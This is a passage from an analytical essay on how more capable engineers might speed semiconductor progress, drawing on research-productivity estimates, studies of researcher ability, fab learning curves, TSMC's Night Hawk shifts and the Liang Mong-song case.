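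Engineers who are 10% more capable may add more or less than 10% to effective effort. R&D budgets also buy equipment and test wafers, and more capable engineers don't come with more of either. If people and equipment contribute equally, so that effective effort rises with the square root of ability, a 10% gain in ability adds only about 5% and the lead falls to about eight months. But making existing engineers more capable doesn't add people who might duplicate a colleague's work. If duplication among extra people is the reason λ is ½, a 10% gain in what everyone achieves would avoid that loss, and the lead would approach 2.7 years.

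I see no way to choose between these adjustments using spending data alone.

### Does it matter how we define an idea?

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed criticism of the study. It begins with the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. For example, a way to use 10% fewer components per transistor is an idea of this kind, because it helps by the same percentage however dense the chip already is.

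But some ideas might add a fixed number of transistors rather than a fixed percentage. Guzey and colleagues calculate that chips were gaining about 1.16 million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. Dividing that by the 18-fold rise in researchers gives a 64,000-fold increase in research productivity. Ideas therefore appear to be getting much harder or much easier to find depending on whether growth is measured as a percentage or in transistors added.

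Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a similar complaint and puts the rise in research effort at 25-fold. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were. It argues that nobody should be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two.

This seems to me a fair criticism of the title. Bloom and colleagues concede that ideas have no natural unit and that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But the choice of unit doesn't affect the estimate of the lead, which uses only the density of chips in each year and the effort that went into them.

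Measuring progress by something other than density changes r, but a 10% gain in effort is still eventually worth 1.4 years of progress at that measure's own pace. Halving a transistor's length and width quadruples density, so an r of 5 for density is an r of 2.5 for line width. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Kenneth Flamm describes how new manufacturing technology cut the cost of making a transistor by 20 to 30% a year on average. At that rate, the cost halved every two to three years, which implies an r between 3.3 and 5.3 if effort grew at 6.7% a year.

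### Whose research counts?

The lead depends on how fast effort grew, so a miscount of effort would matter more. Estimates of that growth have changed a lot. *Report from NBER* (2017), a post on an engineer's blog, reproduces an early abstract that put the rise at more than 75-fold. By September 2017 the estimate was 18-fold.

Bloom and colleagues also tried other ways of adding up the budgets. The narrow count multiplies each firm's R&D by the fraction of its patents that are in semiconductor technology. The broad count includes all the R&D of specialist chip firms and applies the patent fraction only to conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. Some versions also halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that make products such as memory chips.

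As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. Average graduate pay would then understate how fast pay for a given level of talent has risen. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) therefore also repeats the calculation with wages that grow one percentage point faster, and with national income per person in place of wages.

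| Measure of research effort | Rise, 1971–2014 | Growth a year | r | Eventual lead from a 10% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 | 1.4 years |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 | 2.0 years |
| Narrow, half weight for conglomerates and memory makers | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 | 1.7 years |
| Broad, half weight for conglomerates and memory makers | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 | 1.3 years |
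| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 | 0.7 years |
| Wages growing one point faster | 12-fold | 5.8% | 6.0 | 1.6 years |
| National income per person instead of wages | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 | 1.7 years |

The last two columns and the rises in the last two rows are calculated from the growth rates. I would ignore the Intel row, because the company was three years old in 1971 and later took over work that other firms had been doing, so its budget grew much faster than the industry's. The other rows give an r of about 4.6 to 7.3 and a lead of 1.3 to 2 years.

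Guzey and colleagues think the true rise could be much smaller still. They begin with the narrow count, which cuts the 18-fold rise to 8-fold. Because chips have gained many new uses since the 1970s, they then suppose that only half of the remaining research still goes toward increasing transistor density, which leaves a 4-fold rise. A fall in researchers' average ability, which they think likely, could cancel out that remaining rise. If ageing companies have also become half as good at getting ideas into production, the effective research behind Moore's law would have halved since 1971.

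They offer this as an exercise and say the true number of researchers is extremely unlikely to have stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues reply that their finding fails only if the world devoted no more quality-adjusted research to Moore's law in 2005 than in 1975, and they ask whether anyone believes that.

Taken together, these corrections imply that abler engineers would help more than the baseline suggests, because a smaller rise in effort means that each unit of effort achieved more. If effort rose only 4-fold, r is about 11 and a 10% gain is eventually worth three years. If effort didn't rise at all, β is zero and a 10% gain raises the growth rate permanently.

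In a letter that Guzey and colleagues published, an employee of two of the companies explains that much of the industry works on sensors, amplifiers, radio chips and power supplies. These products use their own manufacturing processes, and many gain nothing from denser transistors. But counting irrelevant research distorts the measured growth in effort only if its share of the total has changed. If half of all chip research was irrelevant in both 1971 and 2014, relevant research still rose 18-fold. The letter makes it plausible that the irrelevant share rose, but doesn't measure the increase.

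The narrow count is flawed too, because it leaves out a lot of chip design. Patents on how a processor organizes its calculations generally go outside the semiconductor class. The share of Intel's patents that were in that class fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Guzey and colleagues take this to mean that most of Intel's R&D no longer concerns semiconductors, but Intel was still a chip company.

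Guzey and colleagues object that the count of researchers for 2014 includes the equivalent of 102,000 from Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, which design chips but have other companies make them. I think the objection is mostly right if progress is measured by transistor density, but not if it is measured by computing per dollar, because much of the recent improvement in that has come from Nvidia's designs.

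### Inputs outside the research budget

Chip researchers also use knowledge and tools that chip companies didn't pay for, such as discoveries in materials science. Bloom and colleagues point out that such help would raise measured research productivity, so it can't explain the fall. This defends their conclusion well, but the estimate of r is still too high if outside help has been growing.

If better computers, software and outside science made each researcher 3% more effective every year, then effective effort grew by nearly 10% a year. That would make r about 3.6 and reduce the eventual lead from a 10% gain to about one year, down from 1.4. The 3% is only an illustration, and I know of no good measurement of it.

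Accounting for learning from production could lower r further. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Chip output has also grown exponentially, so experience in the fab might explain some of the progress attributed to research in the equation. If experience explains half of the progress, r for research is about 2.6 and the eventual lead is about eight months.

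I doubt that experience explains as much as half of the growth in transistor density. Making the same chip many times improves its yield and lowers its cost, but shrinking the transistors takes new materials, machines and designs. Experience is a more plausible explanation for the fall in cost per transistor. But even there, someone has to work out why a wafer failed, and smarter engineers should learn more from each failure.

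None of these ratios proves that research causes progress. If density had risen 35% a year regardless of research, and companies had raised their research budgets only because chip sales grew, the calculation would still give an r of 5. We have good reasons to think that engineers' work causes the improvements, but we can't tell how strongly from two smooth upward trends.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for estimating equations like Jones's, gives a similar warning. Good data on inputs and outputs are often scarce, the assumed equation may be wrong, and inputs and outputs tend to move together so closely that it is hard to tell cause from coincidence. The method used here, dividing one growth rate by the other, is the crudest the survey covers. A more convincing estimate would use cases where research effort changed abruptly while other conditions stayed the same.

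Still, chips are a favourable case for this kind of estimate. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the general conclusion that Bloom and colleagues draw, but treats Moore's law as perhaps their most compelling evidence. The target was clear, and progress was steady for more than 40 years. Total factor productivity, the measure used for the whole economy, is a far worse measure of progress. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2% in the US between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000.

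### When the curve steepens

The data on research effort end in 2014, and density growth has since slowed to about 6% a year on TSMC's roadmap. With λ = 1 and r = 5, if companies had merely held research effort constant, growth would fall from 35% to about 21% after ten years and 15% after twenty, and would take nearly 70 years to reach 6%. So either research on density has collapsed, which seems very unlikely, or the problems have become harder much faster than a β of 0.2 implies. The second explanation is easy to believe, given how small transistors have become.

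If research effort still grows at about 7% a year, r for density is now slightly below 1. A 10% gain in effective effort would still eventually put progress 1.4 years ahead, but 1.4 years of progress now makes chips about 9% denser, down from about 61%. At a hard physical limit, even brilliant engineers would gain nothing from the lead unless they found a different kind of device.

Computing per dollar still doubles every two years or less, so a lead of 1.4 years would mean a much larger improvement in it. But nobody has repeated the count of research effort for this measure, and the lead depends on how fast the budgets of Nvidia and other design firms have grown. If effort has been growing 15% a year, r is only a little above 2, and a 10% gain would eventually put computing per dollar about eight months ahead.

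## How much does a researcher's ability matter?

The leads calculated so far all start from a 10% gain in effective research effort. How much abler engineers would need to be to supply that gain depends on how much output varies between one researcher and another. In 1957 William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor and at the time Gordon Moore's employer, published a study of this in the journal of the Institute of Radio Engineers. He counted what the staff of large government, industrial and university laboratories had published. (Shockley's later claims about race and intelligence are discredited and play no part in the argument.)

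Researchers' output was extremely uneven. Zener (1968) reproduces a typical case, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote much of the total. Shockley noticed that the logarithm of output roughly followed a bell curve. This pattern arises when a quantity is the product of many independent factors, because the logarithms of the factors add up.

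Shockley listed eight factors in producing a scientific paper, including choosing a good problem, recognizing a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and taking criticism well. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸), while someone 50% better at only one would publish 50% more. Shockley also thought that a scientist's rate of invention might rise steeply with the number of ideas they could keep in mind at once. If an invention needs four ideas together, a person who can hold five ideas has five combinations to try, and a person who can hold six has 15.

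The shape of the curve doesn't prove this explanation. Zener fitted Shockley's data from the Los Alamos laboratory with three factors, and argued in Zener (1970) that the samples were too small to distinguish Shockley's curve from the alternatives. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), an informal review of research in several fields, reports that this is still hard. The choice of curve matters because some of the alternatives imply that the very best people produce a much larger share of the total.

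Luck can also compound, because a scientist who happens to join a good laboratory may get a good problem, good colleagues and then more money. If the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1, the most productive 10% of researchers produce 39% of the work. But if half the variance is luck that won't recur, the most able 10% can expect to produce only 28%.

Publication counts are also a poor measure for chip engineers. Many publish little because their employers want results kept secret, and publishing habits differ even among those who do publish. Computer scientists, for instance, mostly use conference proceedings instead of journals, as *Productivity of a Scientist* explains.

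### Did researchers get less able as their numbers grew?

If people differ this much, the average researcher's ability depends on who becomes a researcher. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the average ability of American researchers fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021, because research expanded and drew in people who would earlier have done something else.

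Each person in their model has a general ability that pays off in any graduate job, a talent for research and a talent for other graduate work. A graduate's pay in job j is

log pay = w_j + z_C + z_j

where w_j is the going rate for the job, z_C is general ability and z_j is talent for that job. People go to college if they expect to gain more than it costs them. Graduates then choose research if it suits them better than the alternatives, counting both pay and how much they like the work. When college becomes cheaper or more rewarding, the new students are people who previously found it not quite worthwhile. They have less general ability than those who would have gone anyway, so the average graduate becomes less able, and so does the average researcher.

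Ekerdt and Wu measure the share of workers who are researchers using the National Survey of College Graduates, which asks people what they mainly do at work. They count someone as a researcher if the person works in a science, engineering or related occupation and mainly does research or development. To extend the series back to 1960, they apply the share of researchers in each occupation to census data. In the figures they presented in January 2025, graduates rose from 10% of the workforce in 1960 to 37% in 2017. Researchers became a larger share of the workforce even though a smaller share of graduates chose research.

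The surveys don't measure ability, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from two patterns in pay. First, earnings spread out after 1960 among both researchers and other graduates, as one would expect if colleges had once admitted a narrow group of very able people and later took a wider range. Second, among people who changed jobs between 2010 and 2015, those who left research had been earning 5.2% less than the researchers who stayed, after adjustment for sex, race and ethnicity. Those who moved into research from other graduate jobs had been earning 13.4% more than the colleagues they left behind. If job changers were nearly indifferent between research and other graduate jobs, the least committed researchers are less able than the average researcher, and expanding research lowers that average.

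Almost all of the estimated fall comes from the growth of college, and very little from graduates' choice between research and other work.

Resampling the data a thousand times changes the 52.6% estimate by only a few percentage points, but changes in the method have moved it more. Ekerdt and Wu put the fall at about 60% in a version from May 2024 and at 49%, for the period to 2017, that November.

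The model's weakest assumption is that pay within a group can spread out only if the mix of people changes. Employers may also have started to pay more for the same difference in skill. By Ekerdt and Wu's sensitivity figures, the estimated fall would shrink to around 45% if a tenth of the widening among both researchers and other graduates had this kind of cause. They show that earnings spread out just as much among researchers under 35, and mostly within occupations, so ageing and a shift between fields can't explain the widening. But these checks don't rule out a change in what employers pay for skill.

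Other evidence supports the direction of the change, but not its size. American scientists and engineers who were young in 1997 had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test than those who were young in 1979, while other workers' scores barely changed. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for year and technology field. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the citation gap could be due to experience, since newcomers now have more to learn before they can contribute. They also cite Danish data showing that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after a 2002 policy expanded doctoral programmes.

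*Productivity of a Scientist* reports that output per scientist stayed fairly stable for a century across 53 million authors. This is some evidence against a collapse in ability, but it's hard to say how strong, because papers have changed so much in length, difficulty and number of authors.

### What a fall in ability would mean for chips

Ekerdt and Wu conclude in their latest abstract that the decline in research productivity, once adjusted for researchers' ability, is half of what economists had documented. Their January 2025 example assumes that the technology of the whole economy grows 1.5% a year. In that example, the adjustment lowers β in Jones's equation from 1.72 to 0.93. This means problems still get harder as knowledge accumulates, but only a little over half as fast as the unadjusted estimate implies.

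The same correction does much less for chips, because research effort there rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, far faster than in the economy as a whole. In Ekerdt and Wu's baseline, ability fell by 37.6% from 1970 to 2021, or about 0.9% a year. Applying that rate to the chip industry would cut the 18-fold rise to about 12-fold. Bloom and colleagues got the same rise when they let wages grow one percentage point faster, which Ekerdt and Wu's estimate suggests was about the right allowance for weaker graduates. With this correction, a 10% gain eventually produces a lead of 1.6 years instead of 1.4. Measured in logarithms, falling ability accounts for only about a seventh of the decline in chip research productivity, compared with nearly half in the example for the whole economy.

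However, this number is for American research in general, and chip companies may have recruited better or worse. If their researchers' average ability didn't fall at all, the lead stays at 1.4 years. If it fell twice as fast as the national average, the lead is about two years. Much of the industry's research also takes place outside the United States. Ekerdt and Wu find a similar expansion of research in 18 rich countries, but these don't include Taiwan or South Korea.

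We can learn only a limited amount about smarter engineers from the model because it keeps the distribution of talent in the population fixed. The 52.6% therefore reflects only who became a researcher. Better teaching and another 60 years of knowledge could still allow today's average researcher to achieve more than the average researcher of 1960.

The model also assumes that ability adds up, so two researchers with half the ability of a third count as much as the third. This assumption should be tested. If only exceptional people can solve some problems, the loss from a falling average depends on whether those people still go into research. If a profession doubled in size by recruiting only mediocre people but kept all its brilliant ones, its average ability would fall while its total output rose.

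### Do test scores predict invention?

A more direct approach is to measure people's ability when they are young and see what they go on to do. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) matched patent records to 1.45 million people born in Finland between the 1950s and 1981, of whom 9,844 became inventors. The data include intelligence test scores for many of the men, because Finland conscripts men and the army tests them at about age 20. The study uses the visuospatial part of the test, a set of pattern puzzles, because upbringing seems to affect it less than the verbal and numerical parts.

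An earlier paper from the same project found a correlation between these scores and becoming an inventor, which *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) describes as significant but relatively weak. But when an outcome is rare, the correlation can be weak even if high scorers are much more likely to achieve it. About 1.2% of the Finnish men were inventors. If the top 16% of scorers were five times as likely to invent as everyone else, the correlation between being a top scorer and being an inventor would still be only about 0.1, because most top scorers would never patent anything.

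Test scores still predict achievement among people who are already far above average. A 2013 study, quoted in the blog post *New Yorker: Practice Doesn't Make Perfect*, followed 563 Americans who had scored in the top 0.5% on the SAT, a college entrance exam, at age 13. Their SAT scores explained 10.8% of the variance in whether they had patents and various kinds of publications more than 30 years later. Adding spatial ability, which the SAT doesn't measure, improved the prediction.

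The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students, provides a harder test and a larger sample. Contestants solve six problems for up to 42 points. Agarwal and Gaule traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, whose average score was 16 with a standard deviation of 11. Comparing contestants from the same year and country, they found that each extra point went with:

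- a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics
- 2.6% more publications
- 4.3% more citations
- a 0.03 percentage point higher chance of a Fields Medal, the field's most famous prize

A score one standard deviation higher goes with about a third more papers and 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success best.

The gap was far wider for exceptional work. Olympiad gold medallists who earned doctorates in mathematics were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with mathematics doctorates from the top ten programmes. This ratio is uncertain because only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won the medal. Still, it fits Shockley's view that being somewhat better at everything makes an enormous difference to the final product.

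Individual ability probably matters more in mathematics than in almost any other field. A mathematician needs little equipment, often works alone, and knows when a proof is right. A process engineer shares machines with hundreds of colleagues and waits weeks for a test wafer. The closest evidence for chip engineers is the broad data above on American scientists, engineers and patents. None of these studies links chip engineers' test scores to the chips they worked on, so any estimate of the effect in the chip industry is a guess.

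### Ability or opportunity?

A high test score at 13 or 20 reflects more than innate ability. Agarwal and Gaule define talent as the ability to solve problems as a teenager, and don't try to separate innate ability from the effects of practice. Family matters too. In both Finland and the United States, people with high-income parents are about ten times as likely to become inventors as those whose parents have the lowest incomes. The Finnish result puzzled the researchers because Finland has low inequality and free universities.

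Parents' education explained much of it. To check whether education itself was responsible, Aghion and colleagues used the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was 19. People who grew up near a university were more likely to get a degree, but the distance shouldn't otherwise affect whether their children become inventors, after allowing for differences between municipalities. Having a parent with a master's degree made a child much more likely to become an inventor. The results were similar among the men with IQ scores. A reform in the early 1970s that put all children in the same kind of school weakened the effect.

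Olympiad contestants from low-income countries went on to write 34% fewer papers and receive 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that coming from a poor country had about the same effect as scoring 13 points fewer. They acknowledge that some of the difference may reflect heavier training for the contest or a preference for better-paid careers.

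Comparisons between high and low scorers probably overstate what a rise in engineers' ability alone would achieve, because high scorers also tend to have had better schools and better-connected parents. Controlling for test scores doesn't fully solve the problem, since upbringing affects the scores too. Swedish research that Aghion and colleagues cite found that mothers' education raises their sons' measured ability.

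The other, more hopeful consequence is that an industry can get more able engineers without anyone becoming more intelligent, by recruiting able people who now do other work. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that the Olympiad contestants would have produced 10% more papers and 17% more citations if those from poorer countries had been as productive as those from rich ones. The 10% happens to match the gain in the earlier examples, but nobody knows whether the chip industry misses talent on the same scale.

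### Three more points of IQ

Small changes in average intelligence produce large changes in the share of people at the extremes. IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and scores roughly follow a bell curve. A score of 145 is three standard deviations above the mean, and 0.135% of people exceed it. If everyone gained three points, 145 would be only 2.8 standard deviations above the new mean, and 0.256% would exceed it.

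| IQ above | Share of people, mean 100 | Share of people, mean 103 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 15.9% | 21.2% | 34% |
| 130 | 2.28% | 3.59% | 58% |
| 145 | 0.135% | 0.256% | 89% |
| 160 | 0.003% | 0.007% | 128% |

If mean IQ rises by three points, the number of people above 145 nearly doubles, but only if the whole curve shifts. A measure that helped mainly children at the bottom, such as treating a nutritional deficiency, could raise the mean by the same amount and leave the top unchanged. The bell curve is also least reliable at the extremes, where there are few people to calibrate the tests against.

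Even with a full shift, research output wouldn't necessarily double. There would be more people above 145, but their average would stay at about 149, so they would be hardly any smarter as a group. An employer who hires only from this range would have more engineers of similar ability to choose from, and hiring more of them would lead to the duplication that λ describes. With λ at ½, 89% more researchers would raise the growth rate by only 37%. Chip companies also hire people below 145. If most of their engineers come from everyone above 115, the pool grows by a third.

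Companies might instead keep the same number of jobs and become choosier, so that each engineer scores three points higher. Three points is a fifth of a standard deviation. Suppose, as before, that the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1, and that it correlates with ability at 0.33, which is what explaining 10.8% of the variance implies. Then

0.2 × 0.33 × 1 = 0.066

so each engineer would achieve about 7% more. If this raised effective effort by the same 7%, it would eventually put chips about a year ahead. The correlation comes from a different kind of achievement in an unusual group of people, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as large.

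The effect also depends on where the extra ability goes, because a chip needs many kinds of work and the weakest step can hold up a team. If a project has four equally long stages, done one after another, and all the brilliant newcomers join one stage and halve its time, the project finishes one-eighth sooner. A company could then complete about 14% more projects in the same time. If the stages run side by side and the slowest sets the pace, speeding up any of the others doesn't finish the project any sooner.

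Mistakes work differently, because any one can ruin the result. Suppose 100 engineers each design one block of a chip, and each has a 99% chance of getting it right. If the chip works only when every block does, it has a 37% chance of working the first time. Replacing ten of the engineers with people who never make mistakes raises this to 40%. Making all 100 engineers 10% less likely to make a mistake has the same effect, and halving everyone's error rate raises it to 61%.

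## What happened when chip companies changed their people or hours?

Fab managers can see fairly quickly whether a change in staff or hours has helped, because they measure yield as they go. These measurements are closer to a fab's daily work than test scores or patents are. Since the 1990s, economists have used them, along with prices and sales, to study how chip makers improve. A few companies have also made bolder changes, such as running research through the night or hiring a rival's star engineer.

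### What production teaches

When a fab starts making a new chip, as many as 90% of them may be faulty. With experience, the company can get that below 10%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated how fast costs fall as companies learn. Their data cover 32 companies and seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, from 1974 to 1992. DRAM from different makers is nearly interchangeable, so they all have to sell it at about the same price.

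Companies don't publish what each chip costs them, so Irwin and Klenow inferred it from market shares. If every company chooses the output that earns it the most, given what its rivals produce, then

cost = price × (1 − s ÷ 1.8)

where s is the company's share of the market and 1.8 is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. A company with 18% of the market must have a cost of 90% of the price, and one with 36% must have a cost of 80%. (The cost here is net of whatever the company will save later thanks to the practice it gets now.)

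Costs fell by about 20% each time a company's experience doubled. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in experience cuts costs by almost 90%. Companies learned about three times as much from each chip they made as from each chip a rival made. Irwin and Klenow found no sign that Japanese companies learned faster than others, despite their reputation for it.

Little of this learning carried over to the next generation of chips. Experience with 4-kilobit chips helped companies make 16-kilobit ones, and experience with 256-kilobit chips helped with 1-megabit ones, but the other five cases showed no clear benefit. Seven companies without DRAM experience successfully entered the market at the 64-kilobit generation, while five experienced ones left.

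This partly settles the earlier doubt that practice in the fab might explain much of the progress attributed to research in the equation. Practice seems to explain a lot of the fall in cost within a generation, but it can't explain much of the step to the next generation if companies have to start learning almost from scratch each time.

The study can't separate engineers' ability from the other things that make one company better than another. Irwin and Klenow give each company a constant advantage or handicap, which would include the effects of better engineers, past research spending and better machines. They also had no data on research after production began, so the 20% includes whatever the engineers worked out during production.

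### Engineers or volume?

To find out why chips are faulty, engineers have to form a theory, change one step and see whether the next wafers improve. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that this deliberate work, and not production volume alone, produces the learning curve.

An earlier version of their analysis used defect counts from a University of California, Berkeley, study of memory, logic and custom chip fabs around the world. According to the summary in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996), a fab could improve a new process faster by assigning more engineers to experiments on it. But its older processes then improved more slowly, because the engineers were taken from them.

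This is good evidence that engineers' attention limits progress in a fab. It also suggests that making engineers more able would help more than moving them between processes. Suppose a fab has 100 engineers and a new process needs 40 of them, which leaves 60 for the older processes. If everyone gets 10% more done, about 36 can handle the new process, and the remaining 64 do as much as 70 did before. The older processes then get about a sixth more attention without taking any from the new one.

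Poor yields are expensive because a company pays for its faulty chips too. The cost of each working chip is the cost of making a chip divided by the yield, so losing 20% of the chips raises the cost by 25%. Appleyard and colleagues calculated what poor yields cost the makers of 4-megabit DRAM, using real yields from eight manufacturing processes and an assumed cost of $1,000 per wafer. With perfect yield, a chip would have cost $15. One early producer with poor yields paid almost $14 more per working chip than the best producer, and another, whose first yields were very low, paid $1,466 more. Entering the market late was generally even more expensive, because the price of a new memory chip drops so fast.

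Some of what looks like the effect of talent turned out to be the effect of how companies organized the work. Fabs did better when the company developed the process in a separate development fab, put that fab on the same site as the factory, and bought identical machines for both. Some of what engineers learn about a process applies only where they learned it, so the company loses that knowledge when it moves the process. These practices mattered much less for makers of custom chips, who tend to change their processes often and in small steps.

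Differences between companies remained even after Hatch and Mowery allowed for all this. More capable engineers could be one reason, but so could better managers or a culture in which people admit mistakes early. Defect counts don't show which of these mattered.

Even excellent engineers can draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment if yields vary for unrelated reasons. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used yield data from five plants to simulate the same controlled experiment at each. Random variation was high in all but the best plants. By the usual rules of statistics, an engineer in a plant with twice as much variation needs four times as many wafers to detect the same improvement. A company that hired brilliant people for a badly run plant would waste much of their ability.

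### Choosing and keeping staff

Hatch and Dyer (2004), in *Human capital and learning as a source of sustainable competitive advantage*, come closer to testing the effect of ability. They studied why some chip makers keep learning faster than others, and found that companies that set education requirements and screened applicants learned faster from production. Training and the way companies deployed their staff also helped.

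A company that chooses its staff carefully probably also chooses its machines and suppliers carefully, so the benefit may not all come from the people. Screening also selects for patience and teamwork, which matter in a fab but aren't what people usually mean by "smarter".

Two other results suggest that a company can't simply buy talent. Companies that hired people with experience elsewhere in the industry learned more slowly, and those with high staff turnover did markedly worse than their rivals. General ability should survive a change of employer, but Hatch and Dyer conclude that much of an engineer's value lies in knowledge of one company's machines, routines and colleagues. Because that knowledge takes time to build up, a company that tries to do in one year what its rival did in five gets less for its money.

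Causation could also run the other way, with a fab's troubles leading it to hire experienced outsiders and its best engineers to leave. But if Hatch and Dyer are right, even a much more capable generation of graduates would need some years inside a company before the company's yields improved.

A more direct measure of engineers' performance is how long they take to solve a problem. Appleyard, Brown and Sattler asked engineers at large chip companies in Japan, South Korea and the United States about their solution times, and examined how these varied with the companies' personnel practices and the engineers' access to information. The obvious next study would combine such times with a test of the engineers' ability, which nobody seems to have done.

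### Research around the clock

In 2014 TSMC changed its researchers' hours and pay to try to speed up a process generation. Samsung and Intel were about to start making 14-nanometre chips, while TSMC didn't expect to mass-produce its 16-nanometre equivalent until the third quarter of 2015. (These numbers are generation names and no longer measure anything on the chip.) "This is a war," Morris Chang, the company's founder and chairman, told the Wall Street Journal, according to Electronic Design's *TSMC pressured as it pursues 16-nm technology*.

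TSMC responded with the Night Hawk programme for its next generation, 10 nanometres. *TSMC Accelerates 10nm Process Project With Ambitious Goal* (Liu, 2014) reported in July that more than 400 researchers were working on it in three shifts, under Chang's direct leadership. TSMC paid them 30% more in base salary and 50% more in bonuses than their colleagues. It aimed to pass Intel within two years.

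Having engineers work three shifts instead of one makes research less than three times as fast. Suppose a test occupies the machines for one day and then needs eight hours of analysis. The machines run all night, but if engineers work only days, many results wait until morning and some analyses stop halfway. The analysis then takes about 19 hours to finish on average, compared with eight if three shifts hand over smoothly. With three shifts, one round of testing takes 32 hours instead of 43, which saves a quarter of the time. The saving falls to 8% if the machines need five days, and to just over 1% if they need a month.

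These figures ignore weekends and assume that engineers make all their decisions at the end. A wafer that spends a month in the fab may stop many times for someone to inspect it, and a night shift would shorten each of those stops. Still, most of the benefit should come from short experiments on a few steps rather than tests of the complete process.

TSMC's annual reports can be used to check whether 10 nanometres came early. They give dates for risk production, when the company makes the first chips before the process is fully proven, and for volume production. The first row of the table comes from TSMC's *Operational Highlights* for 2013, prepared early in 2014, months before Liu's article. The other rows come from the later editions of TSMC's *Technology Leadership*.

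| Annual report | 10 nm risk production | 10 nm volume production | 7 nm risk production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | planned for 2015 | planned for 2016 | no date |
| 2014 | planned for 2015 | planned for 2016 | planned for 2018 |
| 2015 | planned for 2016 | start planned for 2016 | planned for 2017 |
| 2016 | | ramp-up began in the last quarter of 2016 | planned for 2017 |

The process didn't come earlier than planned. TSMC's *Technology Leadership* for 2015 shows that risk production had slipped by a year. In June 2014 Chang had told shareholders that TSMC and an important customer would have tape-outs in about a year. Customers began sending in designs in the first quarter of 2016, six to nine months later than he had forecast, according to TSMC's *Technology Leadership* for 2016. Volume production did start in the year TSMC had promised, but only in the last quarter.

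Night Hawk could still have helped. TSMC had to print each of the finest layers in several passes, which made the process difficult, and without the extra shifts it might have arrived in 2017. Intel's 10-nanometre process, originally due around 2016, didn't reach high volume until 2019. TSMC's managers may also have had the night shifts in mind already when they set the 2016 date. So although the process didn't arrive far ahead of plan, we can't tell from the dates whether it would have arrived later without Night Hawk.

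The two press accounts also disagree about which process the night shift worked on. Liu connects it with 10 nanometres, whereas Electronic Design describes hundreds of engineers on a new overnight shift working toward 16-nanometre production. If some of them worked on 16 nanometres, the 10-nanometre dates understate what the shift achieved. The annual reports for these years give no earlier target for 16-nanometre volume production to compare with the actual date.

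The effect of ability can't be separated from the other changes in Night Hawk, which covered more of the day, paid more and probably added people. It may have used TSMC's best researchers, but other work would then have gone without them, as in the fabs that Hatch and Mowery studied. Higher pay can also inflate estimates of research effort. By the usual measure, 400 people paid 30% more count as 520, even if the extra money only made up for lost sleep.

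### One engineer, three companies

The best-known case of a single engineer moving to a rival is Liang Mong-song, who joined TSMC in 1992 and became one of its senior research directors. He left in February 2009 and later that year began teaching at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, which has close ties to Samsung. He officially joined Samsung in July 2011, a few months after his non-compete agreement with TSMC expired.

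TSMC took Liang to court. In 2014 Taiwan's intellectual property court ordered him not to disclose TSMC's trade secrets and barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, although the agreed period was long over. The Supreme Court upheld the order in August 2015. By then Samsung had been mass-producing 14-nanometre chips for months, ahead of TSMC's 16-nanometre ones. The ruling dealt with what Liang could do in future and did not settle how much of Samsung's process came from TSMC.

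TSMC argued that a good deal of it did. Its expert report compared the two companies' transistors and found that they had grown more alike over successive generations. The report predicted that structure alone might not be enough to tell the 14- and 16-nanometre chips apart. This similarity is consistent with a leak of secrets, but companies that buy the same machines and work within the same physical limits tend to reach similar designs, and any of them can cut open a rival's chip to study it.

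Samsung also had plenty of other help. It had developed earlier processes with IBM and other partners, and it was spending heavily, announcing a $14.7 billion plant in 2014. Other TSMC engineers had moved to Samsung too. Liang may have contributed mainly by knowing which of several ways to make the new FinFET transistor, whose channel stands up like a fin, would work in a factory. His doctoral supervisor at Berkeley, Chenming Hu, was one of the FinFET's inventors. But Intel had been selling chips with such transistors since 2012, so other chipmakers already knew the design could work.

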